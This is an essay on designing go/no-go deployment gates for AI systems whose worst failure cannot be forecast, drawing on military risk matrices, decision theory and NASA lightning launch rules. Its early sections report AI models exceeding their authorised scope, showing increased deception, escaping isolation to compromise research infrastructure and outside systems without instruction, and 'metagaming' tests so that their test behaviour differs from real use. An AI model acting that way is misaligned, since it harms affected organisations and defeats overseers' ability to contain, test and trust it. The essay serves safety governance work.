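# Deployment gates for AI systems whose worst failure cannot be forecast

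## What is a deployment gate, and when can severity not be forecast?

A deployment gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if it meets conditions written down beforehand. Rocket launch teams use such gates before liftoff, and drug regulators use them between the phases of a trial. Each condition is called a go/no-go criterion. A hold is a stop at the gate that lasts until the unmet condition is met.

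AI companies now use gates too. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had fallen short of the company's standards for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done. Both shortfalls were observed in the model's behaviour, whereas most gates in older industries rest on an estimate of how much damage would follow release.

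*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the frontier moves whenever a stronger model appears. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An evaluation, in the static form that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes, is a fixed set of tasks on which the developer scores the model's responses against defined criteria.

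OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research from internal and external deployment. During research, models stay inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, and external deployment is use by customers or the public. A gate can come before either stage of deployment.

### Probability, severity and the risk matrix

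Safety engineers had a vocabulary for all this long before AI developers needed one. A compact source is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. (The Department issued a Change 1 in September 2023, which AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists; the figures here come from the 2012 text.)

The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes unintended death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. For example, a cracked fuel line is a hazard that could lead to a fire, which is the mishap. Probability is the likelihood that the mishap occurs, severity is the magnitude of its potential consequences, and risk combines the two. The standard's list of definitions omits exposure, but the procedure depends on it, because the proper authority has to accept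 a risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For an AI system, exposure means the people, systems and permissions within reach of a failure, so an agent that can delete a database creates more exposure than one that can only read it.

Severity has four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put at least three people in hospital, or losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal begins at a lost working day or $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Where engineers have no data on frequency, they fall back on verbal descriptions such as "unlikely,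 but possible". The matrix then assigns a risk level to every pair:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the fuel-line fire could kill someone and engineers rate its probability as Remote, the risk is Serious, and a representative of the users must formally concur before the authority accepts it. If a redesign makes the fire Improbable, the risk drops to Medium and that concurrence is no longer required. The probability and severity ratings together therefore determine who must agree before the risk is accepted.

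If the severity is unknown, a mishap whose probability is rated Occasional could have a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. These are all the possible levels, so the probability alone does not narrow down the risk.

A cautious engineer could reasonably read every entry from the Catastrophic column by default, but the decision would then depend entirely on probability, which is itself close to guesswork for a failure without precedent. The column also has no upper limit, so it covers both a mishap that kills one person and one that destroys a city. The label "Catastrophic" is therefore accurate but not much help for a system whose peak harm (the harm done by the worst failure it could cause) might be thousands of times greater than $10 million.

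Let *p* be the yearly probability of a failure, *s* its severity in dollars, and *L* the largest expected yearly loss that a regulator will accept. The gate opens if *p* × *s* ≤ *L*, or equivalently if *p* ≤ *L*/*s*. Suppose *L* is $1,000. If the failure would cost $10 million, its probability must be at most one in 10,000. If it would cost $10 billion, its probability must be at most one in 10 million. Someone who cannot tell which severity applies does not know how reliable the system has to be to within a factor of 1,000. If *s* has no upper bound, no probability above zero is low enough to open the gate.

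Real limits avoid this by fixing the severity first. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Because each limit specifies the harm, the regulator only has to limit its probability. Regulators concerned with accidents of many sizes can plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths and draw a limit across the plot, but they still need some idea of how many deaths the plot must cover.

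### Four reasons for a blank

The severity entry can be missing for different reasons, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another.

One reason severity can be hard to forecast is that past losses are weak evidence of how large the worst loss could be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, contrasts aviation, where regulators have empirical data and well-understood failure modes, with frontier AI, where historical data are lacking. But a longer record would not by itself solve the problem. By the end of September 2026, several security breaches by AI agents were public, including one in which an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, as Rai notes. The average loss from those incidents would not set an upper limit on the next one. Where losses are heavy-tailed,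 so that a single event can outweigh all the earlier ones combined, the average may be a poor estimate even of a typical loss.

Harm also depends on where people use a system and who they are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model, Astra, that the company judges able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". In a secure sandbox, the model can't use that skill on anything of value. The risk rises in internal deployment, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account, because staff can connect a model to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. After external release, the developer no longer chooses the setting. Koessler and colleagues list further factors outside the model,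 including the number, skill and willingness of malicious users and how well society has prepared. For example, a model that helps chemists to design medicines might also help a terrorist to design a toxin, but testing the model alone can't show how many terrorists will try.

Sometimes nobody knows how the failure would happen. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the agents were not instructed to target Hugging Face. Analysts normally estimate severity from a risk model, which maps the pathways from causes to harms. Koessler and colleagues consider a complete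 map extremely difficult to produce for a general-purpose technology and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. If a pathway is missing from the map, the severity estimate will be too low, and analysts cannot detect the omission from the estimate itself.

Finally, the system changes. A certified aircraft stays much the same between testing and service, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months with one that may behave differently. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by Rai, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, so a forecast based on the older model's record would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as a general obstacle to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company expects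 it to be difficult to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Test environments also go out of date, because those that one generation of models took for real may look obviously artificial to the next.

A developer can reduce much of the uncertainty about context by limiting who uses a model and what it can access. Even when severity cannot be forecast, it can be limited, because a model with no users and no network connection can do only so much harm. This limit holds only while the isolation holds, and in July the isolation failed. Collecting more incident reports helps with familiar failures but helps less with new mechanisms or new models.

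### Risk-based and condition-based gates

A risk-based gate compares an estimate of harm with a limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues call the limit a risk threshold and describe this process as the usual practice in other industries. An advantage of this approach is that the limit directly concerns harm to society. It can also put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not spend heavily on the lesser danger. Setting the limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding what is acceptable after it sees its results.

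However, according to the same paper, current estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Unknown severity strengthens that incentive, because an analyst who wants the system to pass the gate can choose a value near the bottom of a very wide range of defensible values for *s*.

At a condition-based gate, the decision-maker marks each item on a list of observable conditions as met, unmet or unknown. The gate opens only if every condition is met, and unknown counts as unmet. Suppose a developer wants to let an agent edit the company's own code. Under a risk-based rule, its staff would have to quantify the harm from the worst edit the agent might make. Under a condition-based rule, they would check whether the agent kept to its permissions throughout a set number of trial tasks, whether a monitor recorded every action, and whether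 the people on duty had practised shutting the agent down. If the monitor's records were missing for part of the trial, staff would keep the gate closed without needing to estimate the harm from the worst edit.

Most AI companies' rules lie somewhere between these two designs. Besides risk thresholds, Koessler and colleagues distinguish compute thresholds, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, and capability thresholds, based on what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Capability is a closer proxy for harm, and a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold may proceed only after adding safeguards. For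 example, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, it was required to strengthen its safeguards.

A capability threshold is an observable condition, but setting one means deciding how much ability is too much, and that decision includes a judgement of severity. Koessler and colleagues want companies to make this judgement openly by defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that is, since this can make the rules too strict. The criticism is fair where someone can estimate the likelihood. Where nobody can, asking only whether the harm is possible is easier to defend, though it still leads to needless restrictions.

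Replacing estimates with conditions does not guarantee a good gate either. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, developers must demonstrate that they meet it, and outside bodies inspect them. AI companies largely govern themselves, and Özcan finds that they loosely define both their conditions and the actions that follow. A condition such as "the model stays within scope" becomes a criterion only when someone has stated how many trials are required, what counts as a breach, and how many breaches are too many.

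Even a gate with a precise condition can make mistakes, either by holding back a safe system (a false alarm) or by passing an unsafe one (a miss). OpenAI reports a study of models that do a lot of "metagaming", which broadly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect the opposite, so a gate that relied on the test alone would have leaned towards false alarms. If a model respected warnings less often in real use than in tests, such a gate would produce misses. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test is useful for ranking models. A ranking is not enough for a gate, though, because the decision is whether a particular model is good enough to pass.

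## How can anyone set a rule without knowing how bad failure could be?

The simplest rule for a gate puts a price on both a false alarm and a miss. Let *C* be the cost of a needless hold, *L* the loss if the gate passes a system that then fails, and *p* the chance that the system would fail. (*L* now stands for the loss itself, which the earlier sum called *s*.) Opening the gate has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Holding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the hold was needless only if the system was safe. The decision-maker should hold when the first figure is larger than the second, which works out as:

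*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a needless hold costs $1 million. If a failure would cost $100 million, the hold point is 1/101, or about 1%. If it would cost $10 billion, the hold point is about 0.01%. A system with a 0.1% chance of failing should pass in the first case and wait in the second, so someone who can't tell which loss applies has no usable rule.

Uncertainty about *L* does not always have this effect. Someone who considers losses of 100 and 10,000 equally likely can use the average, 5,050, and hold when *p* is above about 0.02%. Solving the formula for *L* can also help. If *p* is one in a thousand and *C* is 1, opening and holding are equally good when *L* is 999, so the decision-maker only has to judge whether the loss from a failure would be larger or smaller than that. But both methods need *p* and *C*. The first also needs a defensible average, and the second cannot settle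 the decision if plausible losses lie on both sides of 999.

### Heavy tails and the dismal theorem

The average loss can be infinite even though every individual loss is finite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly large losses become rare.

If *m* is $1 million and *a* is 2, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $1.8 million to the average, losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute $180,000, and each further tenfold band contributes a tenth as much as the one before. The average is $2 million. If *a* is 1 instead, every band contributes the same $2.3 million and there is always another band, so the average is infinite. If *a* is below 1, each band contributes more than the one before.

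Real average losses are finite because no loss can exceed the value of everything on Earth, but the average depends heavily on where the analyst puts the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is about $32 million if the ceiling is $1 billion, and about $1 billion if the ceiling is $1 trillion.

Future losses can also exceed the largest past loss. If 19 losses have come from one unchanging process, the chance that the twentieth will be the largest so far is one in 20. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, a loss that breaks the record has a one-in-ten chance of being at least ten times the old record, however high that record was. Under a thin-tailed distribution, such a jump is practically impossible. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, illustrate the difference with body weight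 and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Earthquake energy is distributed more like wealth.

An analyst who assumes a thin tail can still end up with a heavy one, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He starts from a normal distribution for the growth of future consumption, which has thin tails if its spread is known. But economists have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, so they must average over every spread the data allow, including some very large ones. This produces a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the loss, like Pareto's. Under the standard assumption about risk aversion, the value of one more unit of consumption rises exponentially as growth gets worse.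 This value rises faster than the tail shrinks, so the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future becomes infinite.

Weitzman then makes the sum finite by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on the value society places on its own survival, measured by how much it would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction. In his illustrative figures, if that value is 100 times annual consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" states that, for any fixed amount of data, the sum grows without limit as that value rises. More data help once the floor is fixed, but no finite amount is enough for every possible floor. The only legitimate way he sees to avoid this result is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

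William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the conditions for this result were too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. According to *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), the result holds only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk, and if the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that last assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10⁻²⁰. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

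Nordhaus also looked for very heavy tails in economic history. He estimated Pareto exponents of about 3.7 to 4.5 from ten-year falls in output per head across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Even with an exponent of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only for people much more risk-averse than Weitzman assumes. The estimate fell to about 2.4 when Nordhaus kept only declines of more than 70%, though with a wide margin of error. This is reasonable evidence against an infinite expected loss from the kinds of disaster countries have already had, such as wars and price collapses. It is weaker evidence about a disaster with a new cause, since none of the 188 records would contain one.

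Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. Nordhaus had challenged a formula for human welfare because it can give extreme results, but he used the same formula in his own climate models. Weitzman thought this only confirmed that the models' conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can check at high temperatures. The asteroid example shows that an infinite value is a poor guide to spending. But if a large finite value replaces it, the decision still depends on how large that value is, which was Weitzman's main point.

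Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policy, so it can't show that one action is better than another. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between policies. A gate should therefore count only the harm that a hold would avoid. He describes a way to check whether the tail matters, using the example of how far builders must stay from a fault line. An analyst works out the distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. The analyst can stop if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

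Nordhaus and Weitzman agree that a firm upper limit on the damage removes the problem. Nordhaus thought ice-core records showed that doubling carbon dioxide could cause at most about 12°C of warming. But Weitzman had already argued in 2009 that the damage would be practically unbounded even if warming had a limit.

### Rules that leave severity out

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to design a test by fixing the rate of one kind of error and then minimizing the other. For a gate, this means choosing a tolerable miss rate and accepting the resulting false alarms, with neither *L* nor *p* in the calculation.

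Suppose that staff measure a warning sign which scores 0 on average for safe systems and 2 for unsafe ones, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. To miss only 1% of unsafe systems, they must hold everything that scores above −0.33, which includes 63% of the safe systems. A stronger warning sign, averaging 4 for unsafe systems, makes the same miss rate much cheaper:

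| Permitted miss rate | False alarms if unsafe systems average 2 | False alarms if unsafe systems average 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

This is probably the most practical rule in this section, because better measurement improves it directly. However, staff need to know how unsafe systems score, and they have no examples if the failure has never happened. They also have to choose a miss rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, which seems hard to do without some view of how bad a miss would be. The rule still requires a judgement of severity, but makes it part of choosing the miss rate, where people can at least see it and argue about it.

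Other rules don't use probabilities. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates it with sealed envelopes. One contains either 201 or 202 Australian dollars. Another might contain only 2 dollars, but might contain 500 million. Wald's rule selects the first, which is why Sniedovich, a mathematician, calls it extremely conservative.

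Minimax regret, a rule that statisticians usually credit to Leonard Savage, gives the opposite answer here, which is to take the riskier envelope. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what someone gets and what the best choice would have given them in the same circumstances. Taking the 201 dollars could mean missing out on nearly 500 million. Taking the riskier envelope would mean missing out on at most 784 dollars, since the best of the others might contain 786.

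At a gate, the regrets are simple:

| | The system is safe | The system would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | *L* |
| Hold | *C* | 0 |

The largest regret from opening is *L* and the largest from holding is *C*, so the rule is to hold whenever *L* is greater than *C*. The decision-maker doesn't need an exact value for *L*, but the rule also ignores *p*, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and an even chance lead to the same decision. The gate stays closed as long as anyone can imagine a failure worse than the loss from waiting.

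A third option, a trial release to 5% of users, makes the rule more useful, but it also makes the size of *L* matter again. Suppose a needless hold causes a loss of 1 unit. If the system is safe, the trial causes a loss of 0.5 through delay. If the system fails, the trial does 5% of the damage of a full release. When *L* is 10, the largest regret is 0.5 for the trial and 1 for the hold, so the trial is better. Once *L* exceeds 20, the trial could do more than 1 unit of damage, so the hold is better. The decision-maker therefore needs an upper limit on *L* and some assurance that a failure won't spread beyond the 5%.

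The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes as a way to find how far data and models can err while the result stays adequate. The user supplies a best estimate, a minimum standard of performance, and a set of widening ranges around the estimate. The robustness of a decision is the widest range throughout which it still meets the standard, and the user picks the most robust decision.

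Suppose the estimated loss from a failure is 100 and the expected loss must not exceed 1. A full release with a 0.2% chance of failure has an expected loss of 0.2, and it meets the standard unless the true loss exceeds 500, which is 5 times the estimate. A restricted release with a 0.05% chance of failure meets the standard unless the true loss exceeds 2,000, which is 20 times the estimate.

Sniedovich proves that the info-gap model is a special case of Wald's maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from all existing theories. His more damaging criticism is that the method starts from the estimate and works outwards, even though under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and the truth may be far away. If the loss in the example could be 10,000, neither release meets the standard, and the robustness scores don't show how likely a loss that large is.

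Ben-Haim (2012) argues that robust decisions are sometimes also likely to succeed. That seems right when errors tend to be moderate, because the option that tolerates a larger error will then meet the standard more often. Sniedovich's objection is stronger when the estimate is little more than a guess. Knowing that an option tolerates an error of a factor of 20 can still be informative, but only to someone with separate reasons to believe the estimate is not wrong by a factor of 100.

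### Waiting, ruin and the cost of delay

A hold has drawbacks, but in 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting also has value when an action is irreversible and more information is on the way. Someone who waits can still act later, and can use the new information to decide whether to risk permanent harm.

Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two years but has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it would also cause a permanent loss of 15. Releasing it now is worth 2 − 1.5, or 0.5 on average, which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose a year of study would reveal for certain whether the system is harmful. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit and leaves a 90% chance of collecting the second, which is worth 0.9 on average. The developer should therefore wait, even though immediate release passes an ordinary cost-benefit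 test.

With a perfect study, the value of waiting is 0.9 whether the loss *L* would be 15 or 15 million, because the developer never releases a harmful system. To choose waiting over releasing now, the developer only needs to know that *L* is greater than 11, where the two options are equally good. If the study misses one harmful system in ten, the value of waiting depends on *L*. When *L* is above 91, the developer should not release the system even after a clean result.

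The argument also depends on learning something during the hold. If the danger shows up only in use, delaying deployment for a year gives up a year's benefit and reveals nothing about the danger. A hold is much easier to defend when it is tied to a specific piece of work whose result could allow deployment.

The precautionary principle is a more general argument for waiting. In its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, as in the Wingspread Declaration issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, requires those who propose an activity to show that it is safe.

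Taleb and colleagues defend the strong form, but only for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Their main argument is that repeating a small risk makes ruin likely. Taking a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin once may seem reasonable, but the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 repetitions, 63% after 10,000, and more than 99% after 50,000. Past survival doesn't show that the action is safe, because anyone who can look at the record has so far avoided ruin.

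This arithmetic assumes the risk stays the same each time. If engineers halved it with every repetition, the total could never exceed about one in 5,000. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as effectively infinite, so Nordhaus's asteroid example is a problem for their argument too. They partly avoid the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations the Earth has survived trillions of times. A new technology has no such record.

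To apply their principle, a decision-maker must know whether harm can spread and whether it is reversible, but doesn't need a probability or a value for *L*. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can often establish this by studying how a system is connected, even without identifying the particular accident. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed and spread, but would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because its accidents are local. Both classifications are open to dispute, but evidence can help to show whether harm stays local.

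In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that delay can also harm people, so the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but denies them good ones in the meantime. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others.

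He does not object to the weak form, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. A gate could likewise tie each stage of release to a level of evidence, though someone would still have to decide how much each stage requires.

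In the hold-point formula, Sunstein's objection concerns *C*, the loss from a needless hold. If patients die while a drug waits for approval, that loss might be 10,000 units instead of 1. If approving a bad drug could also cause a loss of 10,000, the hold point rises from 0.01% to 50%. Someone who knows neither figure can't tell whether the hold point is near 0% or 100%.

Restricting the precautionary principle to ruin answers this objection when only one of the choices could be ruinous, but not when both could be. For example, Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to large-scale nuclear power, but if coal replaced it, that would add to the warming that Weitzman feared might have no upper limit.

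## How do rocket launch rules handle dangers that cannot be forecast?

Rocket launch rules deal with unpredictable dangers in two ways. Some rules stop a countdown when an observable condition is wrong, without anyone estimating how bad the accident would be. Others limit how many people a rocket could hurt if it failed. The lightning launch commit criteria, which American launch sites use to keep rockets away from electrified clouds, are a well-documented example of the first kind.

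When lightning hits a rocket, the rocket itself has usually triggered it, in a cloud that was producing none. *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes such strikes as difficult to predict. For most spacecraft, enough protection to survive a strike would cost and weigh too much, so launch teams have to avoid the danger.

### Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67

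Many clouds hold an electric field too weak to cause lightning. A rocket climbing through such a cloud trails a long plume of hot, ionised exhaust, which strengthens the field around it. According to *The 2009 Update to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (McNamara, Roeder and Merceret, 2010), a large launch vehicle can amplify the field by a factor of 100 or more. If the field becomes stronger than air can withstand, lightning tends to strike the tip of the rocket, run along or into it, and follow the exhaust towards the ground.

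This happened to Apollo 12 on 14 November 1969. A cold front was bringing showers, cloud and thunderstorms to central Florida as launch day approached, according to *A Slower Pace*, a chapter of NASA history. But there was no lightning at launch time, so the launch broke none of the weather rules then in force. President Nixon was attending and mission control didn't want a delay, according to FOX Weather's *How lightning striking Apollo 12 forever changed NASA's launch weather policies*. Lightning struck 36.5 seconds after liftoff. It disconnected all three fuel cells from the spacecraft's main circuits and left two batteries, normally reserved for re-entry, carrying the main load, according to Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. The crew recovered and completed the mission.

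The rules had already allowed one dangerous launch, and they allowed another on 26 March 1987. The uncrewed rocket Atlas-Centaur 67 triggered lightning shortly after leaving Cape Canaveral, and the strike led to the loss of the rocket and its payload. Officials then completely overhauled the rules and set up the Lightning Advisory Panel, a group of scientists who recommend changes to them. According to NASA (2023), no rocket has intercepted or triggered lightning during an American launch since. The current rules are in NASA's standard NASA-STD-4010A.

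That record is encouraging, but it can't show how safe the rules are. If lightning hit three launches in every 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance of 1,000 launches in a row without a strike. Many launches also take place in fine weather, when the rules make no difference. Researchers later got better evidence by measuring the clouds.

### Distances, waiting times and electric fields

The rules use distance from the flight path, time since the last warning sign, and readings from field mills, which are ground sensors that measure the electric field in volts per metre. Distances are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km.

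The launch operator must wait 30 minutes after any lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path. The operator can skip the wait only if the cloud that produced the lightning is more than 10 nautical miles away, a working field mill is within 5 nautical miles of each discharge, and all the relevant electric field readings have stayed below 1,000 volts per metre for at least 15 minutes.

A separate rule covers the electric field near the ground. If any field mill within 5 nautical miles of the flight path measures 1,000 volts per metre or more, the operator must wait 15 minutes before launching. There are exceptions for clear skies and for skies with only warm clouds, but they are narrower at 1,500 volts per metre or more.

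For cumulus clouds, the distance depends on the temperature at the cloud's top. Colder tops belong to taller clouds, which contain more of the ice that builds up charge. A rocket may not fly through a cumulus cloud whose top is at −5°C or colder. It must stay more than 5 nautical miles away if the top is at −10°C or colder, and more than 10 if it is at −20°C or colder.

Anvil clouds, the flat sheets that spread from the top of a thunderstorm, can stay charged after the lightning stops. If one is still attached to its storm and lies between 3 and 5 nautical miles from the flight path, the operator must wait three hours after the last lightning, unless all the anvil cloud within 5 nautical miles is below freezing.

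None of these rules includes an estimate of damage. Willett and colleagues note that crewed and uncrewed launches from all federal sites follow the same rules, so a capsule carrying astronauts and a rocket carrying a weather satellite would both wait 30 minutes after nearby lightning. On launch day, the team doesn't estimate the probability of a strike either.

The scientists who design the rules aim to keep rockets out of electric fields above 3,000 volts per metre. To justify relaxing a rule, they typically want the chance of meeting such a field to be at most one in 10,000. Choosing that probability, like choosing the permitted miss rate in Neyman and Pearson's method, requires some judgment of how bad a lightning strike would be. But the scientists choose it long before any particular launch, when no rocket is waiting on the pad.

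### Missing evidence and unlisted hazards

Under the NASA standard, the operator must have "clear and convincing evidence" at launch time that no criterion is violated, so missing evidence counts against launching. For example, if the only field mill near a lightning discharge is broken, the operator can't use the exception to the 30-minute wait, even if the sky looks harmless.

The same applies to a suspicious reading. When one field mill shows 1,600 volts per metre under a clear sky, the sensor is probably faulty, but the operator may disregard the reading only if at least two working mills within 3 nautical miles of it have read below 1,000 for 15 minutes and no other mill near the flight path shows a high reading. Staff can't switch off an instrument to avoid a bad result. When they can't tell which of two cloud types they are seeing, they apply the rules for both, and McNamara and colleagues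 explain that one "red" result makes the whole evaluation red.

A missing observation doesn't always stop a launch. If observers can see the base of a cloud layer but not its top, and the radar echo is below a set level, they treat the layer as having no thickness, because the radar provides other evidence that the cloud is harmless.

The rules also cover lightning dangers outside the listed criteria. If the weather team sees one, it must report it to the official who gives final approval, and that official must not launch if the danger is real. The weather officers call this the "Good Sense" rule. Willett and colleagues apply it to volcanic plumes, which have no rule of their own because scientists don't understand well enough how the plumes become charged or what happens when a rocket hits the particles.

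Although a suspicion of danger can stop a launch, an operator who wants to replace a criterion with a less restrictive one must demonstrate "clearly and convincingly" that the alternative is at least as safe, so a hunch that conditions are fine is not enough to launch. This arrangement would suit many other gates, but it relies on managers listening to the people who raise concerns, which they failed to do before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

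A criterion is also useless if nobody can check it at the moment of decision. Until 2009, an operator could ignore seven of the other rules if the electric field along the whole flight path had stayed low for 15 minutes. This was the most direct test available, since the field triggers lightning. But measuring it would have required a fleet of aircraft, and they had to leave the area about 12 minutes before launch, so the field could have changed after the last measurement. Officials removed the test and kept the indirect signs that staff could observe during a countdown, such as cloud temperature and distance.

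### Relaxing a rule by measurement

Strict rules delay many launches that would have been safe. To find out which delays were unnecessary, researchers flew an aircraft through and around Florida storm clouds in 2000 and 2001. They measured the electric field at the aircraft with instruments called field mills and compared it with the radar echo from the same cloud. They wanted a radar reading that would be low only when the field was below 3,000 volts per metre.

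In *Analysis of Proposed 2007-2008 Revisions to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, Dye, Krider and colleagues calculate the reading by multiplying the average strength of the radar echo in a block of cloud by the cloud's thickness. The block extends 5 km north, south, east and west of a point on the flight path, and from the freezing level to the cloud's top. In anvil clouds where the result was below a set threshold, a statistical analysis put the chance of an electric field above 3,000 volts per metre at less than one in 10,000.

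Under the 2005 rules, a rocket could fly through an anvil cloud attached to its storm if the radar reading was low and three hours had passed since the last lightning. The 2009 rules dropped the three-hour wait if the nearby anvil was entirely below freezing and the radar reading was valid. The research behind this change also made one rule stricter. It led officials to define the edge of an anvil cloud by a weaker radar echo, so clouds counted as larger and rockets had to stay further from their centres.

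Dye and colleagues also proposed reducing the usual 5-nautical-mile distance to 3 for anvil clouds and for the debris clouds left by decaying storms. They had data from only 18 anvil clouds and 11 debris clouds. In 74 measurements taken 6 to 12 km outside those clouds, the strongest field was about 1,000 volts per metre, a third of the danger level. To allow for the small sample, they raised both the average and the spread by three standard errors and assumed a normal distribution. They calculated the chance of exceeding 2,000 volts per metre as about four in 10 million. The chance of exceeding 3,000 was too small for their spreadsheet to calculate.

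Because a normal distribution can understate extreme values, they also fitted a different curve to the highest readings. With that curve, the estimated chance of exceeding 3,000 volts per metre was below one in 100 million at every distance they examined outside the cloud.

Such small probabilities can't be taken literally when they come from 29 clouds, because they depend heavily on the curve the analyst chooses. Weitzman described the same problem with the tails of climate damage estimates. The choice of method can also matter a lot. In the same paper as the 29-cloud estimate, a simpler analysis of anvil clouds, using radar readings on both sides of the threshold, put the chance of a dangerous field at about two in 1,000, or 20 times the usual limit. Dye and colleagues preferred the earlier analysis because its method was more rigorous.

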